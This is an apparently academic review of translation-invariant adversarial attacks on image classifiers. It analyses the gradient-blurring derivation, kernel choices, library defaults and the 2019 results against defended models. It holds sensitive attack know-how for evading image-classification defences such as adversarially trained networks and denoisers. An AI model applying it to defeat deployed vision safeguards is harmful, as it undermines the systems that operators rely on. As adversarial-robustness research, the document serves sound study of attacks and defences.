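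That last step is not part of the proof, which involves only one network. Yun and colleagues supported it by measuring how similar successive gradients were in different attacks, and found that transfer tended to rise with similarity. However, the attack with added Gaussian noise had the most similar gradients but transferred slightly less well than one of their other combinations. They conclude that other factors may matter too. They also cannot confirm that every augmentation they used meets the theorem's conditions, which cover noise added to an image but not, for example, a shift of its contents.

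Blurring averages over neighbouring pixels of one gradient rather than over copies, but it can still reduce noise. If the errors at different pixels are independent, a uniform 7 by 7 kernel divides their variance by 49 and requires only one gradient computation. But blurring also introduces bias, because it destroys useful signal that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. On the noise account, blurring should therefore help if the signal is coarse and the errors are fine-grained. This condition may be more realistic for defended targets, since Gu and colleagues' survey cites an observation that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, especially in adversarially robust models. Yun and colleagues' experiments cannot isolate the effect of blurring, because their main baselines and best combinations all include the translation-invariant kernel.

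### Flat regions of the loss

Flatness theories explain transfer by the shape of the loss around the finished adversarial example. Two networks that learned the same task may have similar but slightly misaligned loss surfaces. An image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss could then have a much lower loss on the target, while an image on a broad plateau would be more likely to keep a high loss there.

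Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two measures of flatness within a radius ξ of the adversarial image x′. Expressed in terms of the loss J, they are

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{\lVert r \rVert \le \xi} \big[ J(x') - J(x' + r) \big], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \cdot \max_{\lVert r \rVert \le \xi} \lVert \nabla J(x' + r) \rVert_2$$

Two measures of flatness are the largest fall in the loss nearby and one based on the steepest slope nearby. Small values mean a flat region. The RAP attack uses the first measure. It finds the nearby change that lowers the loss most, then adjusts the image to raise the loss even with that change applied. The PGN attack penalises steep gradients instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can lead to "deceptive flatness", a small level patch surrounded by steep drops, and their own attack minimises a weighted sum of both measures.

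They also offer a theoretical guarantee of transfer. Its first part, which follows almost directly from the definitions, limits how far the surrogate's loss can fall near the adversarial image. They then extend the guarantee to the target model with a bound borrowed from research on models that must work on unfamiliar kinds of data. They also assume that a model on which the attack achieves a higher loss will be fooled more often, and support this with results from two attacks on seven target models. The assumption is reasonable, but the attacker still cannot predict the loss on an unseen model, because any valid bound has to allow for the difference between the two models, which the attacker cannot measure.

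Flatness does not directly explain why blurring would help, because flatness depends on the loss at neighbouring images and a blurred gradient comes from only one image. Actually averaging over shifted copies would favour images whose loss stays high when they are shifted, which is flatness in only a few of many directions. Zhang and colleagues list the translation-invariant method among the transformations that an attacker can combine with gradient-based attacks like theirs, but they do not derive whether blurring leads to flatter regions.

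### Interactions between perturbed pixels

The most ambitious attempt at a common explanation borrows from game theory. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, treat the perturbed pixels as players who cooperate to fool the surrogate. Let v(S) be the attack's effect when only the pixels in the set S are perturbed. The interaction between pixels a and b is then

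$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[ v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\}) + v(S) \big]$$

where S ranges over sets of other pixels, with the weights that game theorists use for the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint reward. If perturbing either of two pixels alone has an effect of 1 and perturbing both has an effect of 5, their interaction is 3. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is that perturbations with large interactions transfer badly, because they rely on elaborate patterns that only the surrogate responds to.

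They tested this on two ResNets and two DenseNets, with perturbations of equal L2 norm. Perturbations with larger average interactions had less effect on the target model. When they added a penalty on interactions to the attack, transfer improved. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, although the penalty may also change other properties of a perturbation. They also proved that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than single-step ones, and that momentum and averaging over Gaussian noise reduce interactions. The proof for momentum uses a modified version of MI-FGSM to keep perturbation sizes comparable.

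*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis by approximating the loss with a quadratic function whose curvature is given by a matrix H. The total interaction for a perturbation δ is then δᵀHδ. Repeated gradient steps inflate the parts of the perturbation that lie along strongly curved directions, which may be what overfitting to a surrogate consists of. For example, if the step sizes add up to 1, a direction with curvature 2 ends up with about 3.2 times the movement that a single step would give it.

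However, the proofs rely on severe simplifications. They ignore terms of the loss beyond the second order, assume that the perturbation does not significantly change which units are active, and usually leave out the sign function and clipping. The argument from interactions to transfer also needs assumptions about how networks resemble one another. One is that the second most likely label usually differs between networks, so a perturbation aimed at the surrogate's second most likely label will suit few targets. Zhang and colleagues themselves call transfer mathematically ill-defined, since nothing is known in advance about how the surrogate and target differ.

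Neither paper proves anything about translation-invariant attacks. Wang and colleagues mention them only as related work. Zhang and colleagues list them, along with input diversity, in a table of methods that improve transfer, but the twelve methods their proofs cover include neither. The most similar method they cover is the patch-wise attack, which takes any part of a pixel's change that exceeds the limit and spreads it over the neighbouring pixels. Their proof that this reduces interactions applies to a classifier with two labels and an attack with infinitely many tiny steps.

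The quadratic model gives a rough prediction for blurring. If g is the gradient and W the blurring operation, a one-step perturbation along the blurred gradient has a total interaction proportional to (Wg)ᵀH(Wg). Once the perturbation is rescaled to its original length, blurring reduces this interaction only if it removes proportionally more of the gradient along strongly curved directions than along others. That depends on whether the network's curvature is concentrated in fine-grained patterns, which the proofs do not address. Leaving out the sign function also matters more here than for most attacks, because blurring changes a step only where it reverses the sign of a gradient component.

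## The derivation of the translation-invariant attack

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong and colleagues derived gradient blurring independently of these theories. They began with class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that count most towards a classifier's answer. Three undefended networks relied on similar regions, while four defended models relied on different ones. Dong and colleagues reasoned that an attack computed at one image is too closely tied to the surrogate's regions to work on a defended model. They therefore looked for a single perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image.

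The maps motivate the method, but no step of the derivation uses them. The largest shift in the main experiments is also only 7 pixels, about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel image. It is not obvious that shifts this small would make up for a difference in the image regions two models rely on.

### From many gradients to one

Let T_ij(x) be the image x shifted by i pixels along one dimension and j along the other, so that pixel (a, b) of the new image holds the old value from pixel (a − i, b − j). The attacker allows shifts of up to k pixels each way, gives each a weight w_ij, and maximises the weighted loss:

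$$\max_{\lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=-k}^{k} \sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij} \, J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\big)$$

This is expectation over transformation with a fixed list of shifts instead of randomly drawn transformations. Each step needs a gradient for each of the (2k+1)² shifted images. With k = 7, that means 225 backward passes per step, or 2,250 for a ten-step attack.

The first move in the derivation is the chain rule. A shift only relocates pixel values, so the gradient at a pixel of the shifted copy belongs to the pixel that the value came from. To get the gradient with respect to the original image, the attacker computes it at the shifted image and shifts the result back:

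$$\nabla_x J\big(T_{ij}(x), y\big) = T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla J \big|_{T_{ij}(x)}\Big)$$

This is exact, apart from pixels that the shift pushes over the edge. The approximation comes next. Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient at the shifted image is almost the same as the gradient at the original:

$$\nabla J \big|_{T_{ij}(x)} \approx \nabla J \big|_{x}$$

All the terms in the sum now contain the same gradient, each time shifted back by a different amount. Adding up weighted, shifted copies of one array is what a convolution does, so

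$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J|_x\big) = W * \nabla J|_x, \qquad W_{i,j} = w_{-i,-j}$$

The attacker computes one gradient and blurs each of its colour channels with the kernel W, which takes little time compared with a backward pass. Dong and colleagues say they chose translation over rotation or scaling because it permits this shortcut. They call the assumption behind it mild and justify it by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, which are supposed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. They acknowledge that real networks are not truly invariant, so they rely on the property only for shifts of 10 pixels or less.

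### The attacks and their kernels

The derivation supplies a gradient but doesn't dictate how to use it, so the blur fits into any of the fast gradient sign attacks. TI-FGSM takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

TI-BIM is the blurred form of I-FGSM:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)$$

TI-MI-FGSM blurs each gradient before normalising it and adding it to the running total. TI-DIM combines the blur with input diversity. "Translation-invariant" in these names describes the perturbation the objective is meant to produce, whose effect persists under small shifts. The blur does not guarantee such a perturbation, and the term does not refer to the classifier under attack.

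Dong and colleagues considered three kernels. The uniform kernel gives every shift the weight 1/(2k+1)². The other two give larger shifts less weight, so that the perturbation still works well on the image in its original position:

$$W^{linear}_{i,j} \propto \Big(1 - \frac{|i|}{k+1}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{|j|}{k+1}\Big), \qquad W^{Gauss}_{i,j} \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{i^2 + j^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The paper prints the linear kernel's fraction ambiguously, but Dong and colleagues' conference poster shows that the denominator is k + 1. They scale each kernel so that its weights add up to 1. This scaling doesn't affect TI-FGSM or TI-BIM, because both use only the sign of the smoothed gradient.

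The Gaussian kernel has a more serious discrepancy. The paper sets σ = k/√3 "to make the radius of the kernel be 3σ", but a radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3. For k = 7, the printed formula gives a standard deviation of 4.04 pixels, while k/3 gives 2.33.

| Kernel with k = 7 | Weight of a 7-pixel shift along one axis, relative to no shift | Share of the total weight on the unshifted image |
|---|---|---|
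| Uniform | 1 | 0.4% |
| Linear | 0.125 | 1.6% |
| Gaussian, σ = k/√3 | 0.22 | 1.1% |
| Gaussian, σ = k/3 | 0.011 | 2.9% |

Later code from Tsinghua University, where Dong and colleagues worked, follows the stated aim. In THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.tta*, part of the ARES attack library, the kernel function samples a normal curve at evenly spaced points from −3 to 3 standard deviations. With 15 points, the spacing is 6/14 of a standard deviation, so one standard deviation is 7/3 pixels, or k/3. *attacker.py*, a third-party implementation, samples the curve over the same range. The square root is therefore probably a misprint, although only the code behind the 2019 experiments could show which width produced their results. The printed formula gives a considerably stronger blur than these programs apply.

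### A one-row example

Suppose the image is a row of five pixels with the gradient (1, −4, 1, 1, 1), and the kernel is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the linear kernel for k = 1. Each blurred value is half the old value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, with zeros beyond the ends of the row. The first pixel's blurred value is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
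| Blurred gradient | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Change under FGSM, ε = 16 | +16 | −16 | +16 | +16 | +16 |
| Change under TI-FGSM, ε = 16 | −16 | −16 | −16 | +16 | +16 |

The single minus sign has become a patch of three. When the attacker blurs the gradient before taking its sign, a pixel with a large gradient can determine the sign of its neighbours. A small gradient of the opposite sign is instead averaged away. With −0.5 in place of −4, all five blurred values are positive. In both cases the perturbation has larger areas of a single sign, and in Dong and colleagues' pictures it looks smoother as the kernel grows.

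The blur flips some of FGSM's signs, and each flip reduces the rise in the surrogate's loss that the linear approximation predicts. Here the predicted rise is 16 × (1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 128 for FGSM and 16 × (−1 + 4 − 1 + 1 + 1) = 64 for TI-FGSM. The attacker gives up half the predicted rise on the surrogate in the hope that patches work better on other models.

### What exact invariance would imply

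The translation-invariant attack smooths the gradient at the original image with a kernel, which is meant to approximate attacking many shifted copies of the image at once. The approximation assumes that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is nearly the same as the gradient at the original. Translation invariance does not support this assumption, because if shifting an image leaves the classifier's loss unchanged, the gradient shifts along with the image.

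Suppose that shifts left the loss exactly unchanged. As with any transformation that preserves the loss exactly, J(T_ij(x), y) and J(x, y) would then have the same gradient. Applying the chain rule to the first of them gives

$$T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla J\big|_{T_{ij}(x)}\Big) = \nabla J\big|_x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla J\big|_{T_{ij}(x)} = T_{ij}\Big(\nabla J\big|_x\Big)$$

In words, the gradient moves with the image. Moving the five-pixel picture one place to the right would move the gradient's −4 from the second pixel to the third, and shifting the gradient back would return it to the second. Apart from edge effects, all 225 gradients would be the same once shifted back, so averaging them would give the same attack as FGSM.

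The convolution requires the −4 to stay at the second pixel when the picture shifts, because only then does shifting the gradient back spread the −4 over neighbouring pixels. A gradient can both stay in place and move with the picture only if it has the same value at every pixel of a colour channel, and blurring such a gradient also leaves it unchanged.

This is a derivation, not an experimental finding, and it appears to be unpublished. Neither the 2019 paper nor the poster discusses it. It shows that if the reason given for the blur held exactly, the blur would be a poor approximation wherever it had any effect. This doesn't rule out that blurring helps transfer. Real networks are only roughly invariant, so the approximation could be partly right, but its accuracy would have to be measured.

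Dong and colleagues checked how shifting an image affects the loss. They shifted each of the 1,000 competition images to all 441 positions within 10 pixels each way, ran the results through four undefended networks and plotted the average loss at each position. The surfaces were generally smooth, so Dong and colleagues concluded that the networks treat a shifted image as almost the same input. But nearly equal losses can have very different gradients. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000u) changes a loss by at most 0.01, yet the ripple's slope reaches 10. To the extent that a flat loss surface is evidence about gradients, it suggests that they move with the image, whereas the convolution requires them to stay in place. The direct test would be to compute the gradient at a shifted image and check whether it is closer to the original gradient left in place or to the original gradient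 shifted with the image.

### How networks respond to shifts

A function is invariant to shifts if moving the input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if the output moves by the same amount as the input. Convolution is equivariant, apart from edge effects. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) illustrates this with the signal (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the kernel (1, 0, 1), which give (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0). Moving the signal one place to the right moves this output by the same amount.

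If every layer behaved like this and the network finally averaged over all positions, its prediction would be invariant. But most image classifiers also subsample, keeping only some positions to save computation. Keeping every second value of the output above, starting with the first, leaves (0, 0, 2, 2, 0), with a sum of 4. After the signal shifts by one place, the same positions hold (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and the sum halves to 2.

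The effect also occurs in real image classifiers. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* cites work by Azulay and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift could severely change the confidence of VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception ResNet v2. Inception ResNet v2 is also one of the four networks whose average losses looked smooth when Dong and colleagues checked them. The two results are compatible because an average over 1,000 images can stay level while the loss on particular images jumps.

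Richard Zhang proposed blurring the signal inside the network before subsampling it. In the example, applying (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) before dropping every second value gives a total of 3 for both positions of the signal. The individual values differ, so the shift can still affect later layers. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (2019) argues that subsampling is only part of the problem. Trained networks typically use small kernels that need not be smooth, and the more a network subsamples, the smoother its kernels would have to be.

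Subsampling also provides a case where the translation-invariant shortcut is exact. If the loss is the sum of the kept values in the example, its gradient with respect to the signal is (0, 2, 0, 2, …) away from the right-hand edge, because each odd-numbered place feeds only outputs that the network discards, and each even-numbered place feeds two that it keeps. The convolution is accurate here because the network is not invariant, so this pattern stays fixed to the sampling grid when the signal moves. Blurring the pattern with (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) gives 1 everywhere, which is the true gradient of the average loss over shifts of −1, 0 and 1 with those weights.

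A real gradient may well be a sum m + f, where m moves with the image and f stays in place. Averaging over real shifts gives m + W∗f, while the convolution gives W∗m + W∗f. The difference, m − W∗m, is the fine detail of the part that follows the image, which blurring removes but real shifting keeps. If m dominates, attacking shifted copies should give nearly the same result as the plain attack, and any large effect of the blur on transfer must come from the smoothing itself.

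Greater invariance would not necessarily make a classifier safer. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, show that for an exactly shift-invariant linear classifier, the margin between two classes depends only on their average pixel values. This is equivalent to the uniform gradient in the exact-invariance argument. In their simplest case, one image has a black dot on grey and the other has a white dot. If the dot differs from the grey by 1 in an image of n pixels, the image's average differs from the grey by only 1/n, so changing every pixel by 1/n is enough to reach the boundary. They also found that more shift-invariant networks were less robust on real data.

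### Smooth gradients, rotation and scaling

The nearest thing to a reply comes from Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, who extend the method and replace its assumption. They do not appeal to invariance at this step. They assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance between images, and that the transformed images lie within a bounded average distance of the original. For shifts, with weights that add up to 1, it follows that

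$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J|_{T_{ij}(x)}\big) - W * \nabla J|_x \Big\rVert_2 \;\le\; L \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \lVert T_{ij}(x) - x \rVert_2$$

This condition is suitable because it concerns gradients and lets them stay in place when the image shifts, but its right-hand side may not be small. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel moves it a long way in pixel space. If neighbouring values typically differ by 10, the shift moves a 299 by 299 colour image an L2 distance of about 5,200, compared with 8,286 for the largest perturbation that a budget of 16 allows. I-FGSM recomputes its gradient at every step because the gradient changes over distances like these. The gradient may change less under a shift than along an attack's path, but the assumption doesn't establish that.

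If the surrogate is invariant, the exact average equals the plain gradient, so a small bound means that the blurred gradient is also close to the plain gradient overall. Blurring could still flip signs at pixels where the gradient is near zero.

Xiang and colleagues mainly wanted perturbations that still work after affine transformations, such as those caused by a moving camera; transfer was a by-product. They leave out shear and reflection and treat the remaining transformations as a shift combined, in either order, with a rotation and a uniform change of scale. They handle the shift with the ordinary translation-invariant convolution. For the rotation and scaling, they convert the blurred gradient to polar coordinates, which describe each pixel by its angle and its distance from the centre. A rotation is then a shift along the angle axis, so they can average over rotations with a second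 convolution before converting the result back.

Scaling is only approximately a shift along the distance axis. Enlarging an image by 5% moves a pixel 20 places from the centre outwards by 1 and a pixel 140 places from the centre outwards by 7, whereas a shift moves both equally. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat scaling as a shift only for slight changes. They report a success rate 35.5% higher than that of expectation over transformation, using about 1% of the computation, and 7.5% higher transfer to six defended models than the best earlier transfer attack. The exact-invariance argument also applies to their method, because a loss unaffected by rotation would have a gradient that rotates with the image.

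*Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) returns to changing the image itself, building a set of inputs by downsampling the image and varying its position at random. This method can no longer rely on a single gradient, but it doesn't need to assume that the gradient stays nearly the same when the image is shifted.

### What "TIFGSM" runs in software libraries

Many researchers take their attacks from libraries, where the name TI-FGSM can mean something other than the one-step attack of 2019. Torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, has a function called `TIFGSM` whose documentation cites Dong and colleagues' paper. By default, it takes ten steps, applies input diversity with a probability of 0.5, and uses no momentum (`decay` is zero). In the terminology of the original papers, this is TI-BIM with input diversity. The function of the same name in THU-ML's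 `ares.attack` package uses both input diversity and momentum.

| | TI-FGSM in Dong and colleagues | TIFGSM in Torchattacks | TIFGSM in THU-ML's ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Budget | 16/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Momentum decay | none | 0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of input diversity | none | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gaussian kernel | 15 by 15 | 15 by 15 | 15 by 15 |

A study that runs these functions with their default settings may credit blurring with effects that have other causes. In Torchattacks, TIFGSM adds resizing and padding (input diversity) as well as blurring to BIM, the library's I-FGSM, so comparing the two probably overstates the benefit of blurring on undefended targets. A comparison with MIFGSM is harder to interpret because MIFGSM uses a momentum decay of 1.0 by default. Switching from MIFGSM to TIFGSM therefore adds blurring and input diversity but removes momentum,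 so the comparison could overstate or understate the benefit of blurring.

In Torchattacks, the DIFGSM function has the same default budget, steps, momentum and input diversity as TIFGSM but no blur, so comparing the two isolates the kernel's effect. To run the one-step attack from the paper, a user has to set the number of steps to 1, the step size equal to the budget and the probability of input diversity to 0. The usage example in the documentation instead sets the decay to 1.0 and the diversity probability to 0.7, so two studies that both name Torchattacks as their source may have run different attacks.

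## The 2019 experiments on defended models

The claim that blurring the gradient improves transfer comes from experiments that Dong and colleagues published with their derivation. They used the 1,000 development images from the 2017 competition to attack four undefended surrogates: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152. The perturbation budget was 16, the multi-step attacks took ten steps of 1.6, and the kernel was a 15 by 15 Gaussian. Eight defended models then classified the attacked images. Each blurred attack had the same settings as its unblurred version, so any difference in their results comes from the blur.

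Three of the eight defences are networks from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017). Two are versions of Inception v3 and one is an Inception ResNet v2. Half of each training batch consisted of one-step adversarial examples, generated using either the network being trained or a fixed undefended one.

Three more defended models are the top entries in the competition's defence track. Dong, Pang and Zhu had helped to build the winner, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a network that removes perturbations. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, small leftover errors in the pixels grow as they pass through a classifier, so the denoiser learns to match the classifier's upper layers instead of the pixels. The runner-up used random resizing and padding (R&P), the defence in *Mitigating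 Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which changes each incoming image in much the same way as the input diversity attack does. The competition entry put this step in front of Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2. Dong and colleagues call the third-placed entry NIPS-r3.

The last two defences, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation (TVM), come from Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. TVM drops random pixels and reconstructs a smoother image from the rest. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 90% of strong black-box attacks.

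### Success rates on the eight defences

The table gives success rates in percent for the weakest pair of attacks, made on Inception v3 alone, and the strongest pair, made on all four surrogates together. DIM is the attack with input diversity.

| Defence | FGSM, one surrogate | TI-FGSM, one surrogate | DIM, four surrogates | TI-DIM, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3, first version | 15.6 | 28.2 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
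| Ensemble-trained Inception v3, second version | 14.7 | 28.9 | 63.3 | 82.7 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 | 7.0 | 22.3 | 45.9 | 78.0 |
| HGD | 2.1 | 18.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| R&P | 6.5 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 81.4 |
| JPEG | 19.9 | 25.5 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| TVM | 18.8 | 30.7 | 64.1 | 79.8 |
| NIPS-r3 | 9.8 | 24.5 | 63.7 | 83.1 |
| Average | 11.8 | 24.8 | 61.9 | 82.0 |

The 82% in the last column is the figure in the paper's abstract. Most of it comes from input diversity and the use of four surrogates, which reach 61.9% without the blur. The blur adds 20 points, mainly where the unblurred attack was weak. Success rates across the defences range from 45.9% to 82.5% for DIM and from 78.0% to 84.8% for TI-DIM.

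Averages over the eight defences show the same improvement for every surrogate.

| Surrogate | FGSM | TI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | TI-MI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 11.8 | 24.8 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 41.1 |
| Inception v4 | 13.1 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 32.5 | 23.1 | 43.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 15.1 | 31.3 | 25.6 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 60.6 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 14.8 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 35.9 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
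| All four | 21.4 | 36.0 | 45.6 | 72.8 | 61.9 | 82.0 |

With a single surrogate, the blur raised the success rate in all 96 combinations of attack, surrogate and defence, by between 4.9 and 31.6 points. With 1,000 images, chance can't explain such consistent increases.

The rates include any images that a defence would have misclassified without an attack, but this inflates them only slightly. Tramèr and colleagues report that their Inception ResNet v2 correctly labelled 97.9% of the clean images in the competition's first development round, for which Kurakin and colleagues used the same 1,000-image development set. FGSM's 2.1% against HGD may therefore be little more than HGD's ordinary error rate.

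### Kernel shape and size

Dong and colleagues compared the three kernels with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Averaged over the eight defences, the success rates were as follows.

| Kernel | TI-FGSM | TI-MI-FGSM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 23.5 | 26.8 | 29.8 |
| Linear | 27.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 |
| Gaussian | 24.8 | 29.5 | 41.1 |

The uniform kernel did worst for all three attacks, by a wide margin for TI-DIM. Dong and colleagues conclude that larger shifts should have lower weights. However, the uniform kernel also blurs more than a linear kernel of the same size. At 15 by 15, its weights have a standard deviation of 4.3 pixels along each axis, compared with 3.2 for the linear kernel. The uniform kernel may have done worse simply because it blurs too much. Dong and colleagues chose the Gaussian kernel for the remaining experiments, although the linear kernel was slightly better for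 two of the three attacks.

They then varied the Gaussian kernel's length from 1 pixel, which leaves the gradient unchanged, to 21 and tested the images on five of the defences. The attacks' success rate rose with the length and levelled off beyond 15, so they chose a 15 by 15 kernel. They made this choice using the same images and some of the same defences as in the main results, which would normally bias those results in favour of the blurred attacks. The bias is probably small here, because the success rate changes little near the chosen length and the gains are large.

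### Smaller gains under an L2 budget

An appendix reports the same experiments with an L2 budget of 10√d, where d is the number of pixel values. This budget is 62.5% of the L2 norm of an FGSM perturbation that changes every value by 16.

The blur helped much less here. From Inception v3, it raised the average success rate from 11.0% to 14.4% for FGSM, from 11.4% to 17.9% for MI-FGSM and from 14.6% to 24.6% for DIM. The 14.4% may be too high, because it includes an 18.8% for TI-FGSM against R&P, where the other three surrogates gave between 7.9% and 13.2%. If the 18.8% is a misprint for 8.8%, the average is 13.2%. With all four surrogates, TI-FGSM did slightly worse than FGSM against four of the eight defences. TI-DIM still did clearly better than DIM, at 62.4% compared with 49.9%.

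The sign function is a more likely reason for the smaller gain under L2 than the smaller budget, because plain FGSM did about equally well under both budgets (11.8% and 11.0%). Only the L-infinity attacks use the sign function, which moves even pixels with tiny, noisy gradients the full distance. If blurring helps largely by correcting the signs of such pixels, there is less to correct under L2. The experiments do not test this conjecture, but the original rationale of attacking shifted copies gives no particular reason to expect such different gains under the two budgets.

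### Undefended targets

For undefended targets, Dong and colleagues switched to a 7 by 7 Gaussian kernel, on the grounds that undefended models already rely on similar image regions. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates in percent were:

| Target | FGSM | TI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate itself) | 79.6 | 75.4 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Inception v4 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
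| Inception ResNet v2 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 30.2 | 34.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| VGG-16 | 49.7 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| ResNet v1-152 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 49.3 | 59.1 |

On the surrogate, one-step success fell by 0.6 to 4.5 points, depending on the network. A drop is expected because TI-FGSM flips some of FGSM's signs. The multi-step attacks' success rates barely fell, since these attacks already fooled the surrogate nearly every time.

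Most of the gains on other Inception networks and ResNet v2-152 are no more than a few percentage points. Many are too small to distinguish from chance individually, but the changes are mostly positive. The blur raised the success rates of FGSM and MI-FGSM in all 40 pairings of a surrogate with a different target. It raised DIM's success rate in 14 of 20 pairings, lowered it in five and made no difference in one.

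The results were different for VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152, where the blur raised success by 10.5 to 15.1 points and 8.1 to 10.9 points respectively, across all surrogates and attacks. TI-FGSM's gain on VGG-16 is about as large as its average gain on the defended models, even though VGG-16 has no defence. Dong and colleagues don't discuss the reason, but it might be image size. Both networks were designed for 224-pixel inputs, and if the testers shrank the 299-pixel images to fit, this would have removed some of the fine detail that plain attacks depend on.

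### The explanation from image regions

Dong and colleagues explain the results by differences in which image regions the models rely on to classify an image, the same idea that motivated their derivation. A plain perturbation often transfers to other undefended models because they rely on the same regions as the surrogate. Defended models rely on different regions, either because they learned from different data or because they transform the image first, so a perturbation less tied to the surrogate's regions should transfer to them better.

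Besides the attention maps, Dong and colleagues cite separate work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who found that the gradients of defended models line up with features that people can see, while those of ordinary models look like noise. The explanation also predicts that the blur will help more against defended models than against undefended ones. The results matched this prediction, with VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152 as the exceptions.

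One of those exceptions is a serious problem for this explanation, however. The original ResNet-152 was among the undefended networks whose attention maps looked alike, and it appears to be the same network as ResNet v1-152, on which blurring added 8 to 11 points. If similar regions made the blur unnecessary, blurring should have added little there. The paper also presents the maps only as illustrations, without measuring how much two models' regions overlap or checking whether less overlap goes with a larger gain.

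The tables also allow a comparison that Dong and colleagues do not make. R&P is the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 with random resizing and shifting in front of it. If blurred perturbations transfer better because they survive shifts, they should gain more against R&P than against the network alone, but their gains were similar or smaller. From Inception v3, TI-FGSM gained 13.3 points against R&P and 15.3 against the network alone. Averaged over the four surrogates, the gains were 16.0 and 15.9 points for FGSM, 18.6 and 20.5 for MI-FGSM, and 25.2 and 26.1 for DIM.

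The random shifts hardly hindered the unblurred attacks either, which left little room for an extra gain. FGSM from Inception v3 succeeded 6.5% of the time with the shifts and 7.0% without them. This is a little surprising, given that *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* found images from iterative attacks to be fragile. In one test the defence padded a 330-pixel image to 331 pixels, and the images transferred poorly even between the four possible positions. Perhaps the few perturbations that fool a different, defended network already tolerate shifts. In that case, something other than sensitivity to shifts usually stops a perturbation from transferring.

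These objections do not rule out a weaker version of the explanation. Defended and undefended models may use similar regions of the image but differ in the fine structure of their gradients, in which case blurring would remove the part they do not share. However, this version no longer depends on shifting the image, and it is close to the rival view that the blur works by making perturbations coarser.

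### Weaknesses in the design

The most important omission is a control for the blur itself. Dong and colleagues compared attacks with and without blurring, which shows that blurring helped but not that it helped by approximating an attack on shifted copies. They could have averaged the gradients computed at a sample of shifted images and compared the result with the blurred gradient. They could also have smoothed the perturbation in a way that can't be interpreted as shifting. Exact translation invariance would make the average over real shifts identical to the plain gradient, so averaging and blurring could easily have given different results.

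They also left out plain I-FGSM because it transfers poorly, so the paper gives a formula for TI-BIM, its blurred form, but no table includes it. I-FGSM seems to overfit the surrogate most, and testing it would have shown whether blurring reduces overfitting without momentum or input diversity. The one-step results are the easiest to interpret because FGSM and TI-FGSM both move almost every pixel by the full 16, which makes their perturbations about the same size. In a multi-step attack, a smoother gradient may keep its sign for longer, so the blurred version could move pixels further within the same budget.

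The experiments used a 15 by 15 kernel on defended models and a 7 by 7 kernel on undefended ones, so differences in the results between the two groups could come from the defences or the kernel size. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence would need results for the 15 by 15 kernel on undefended models, but there are none.

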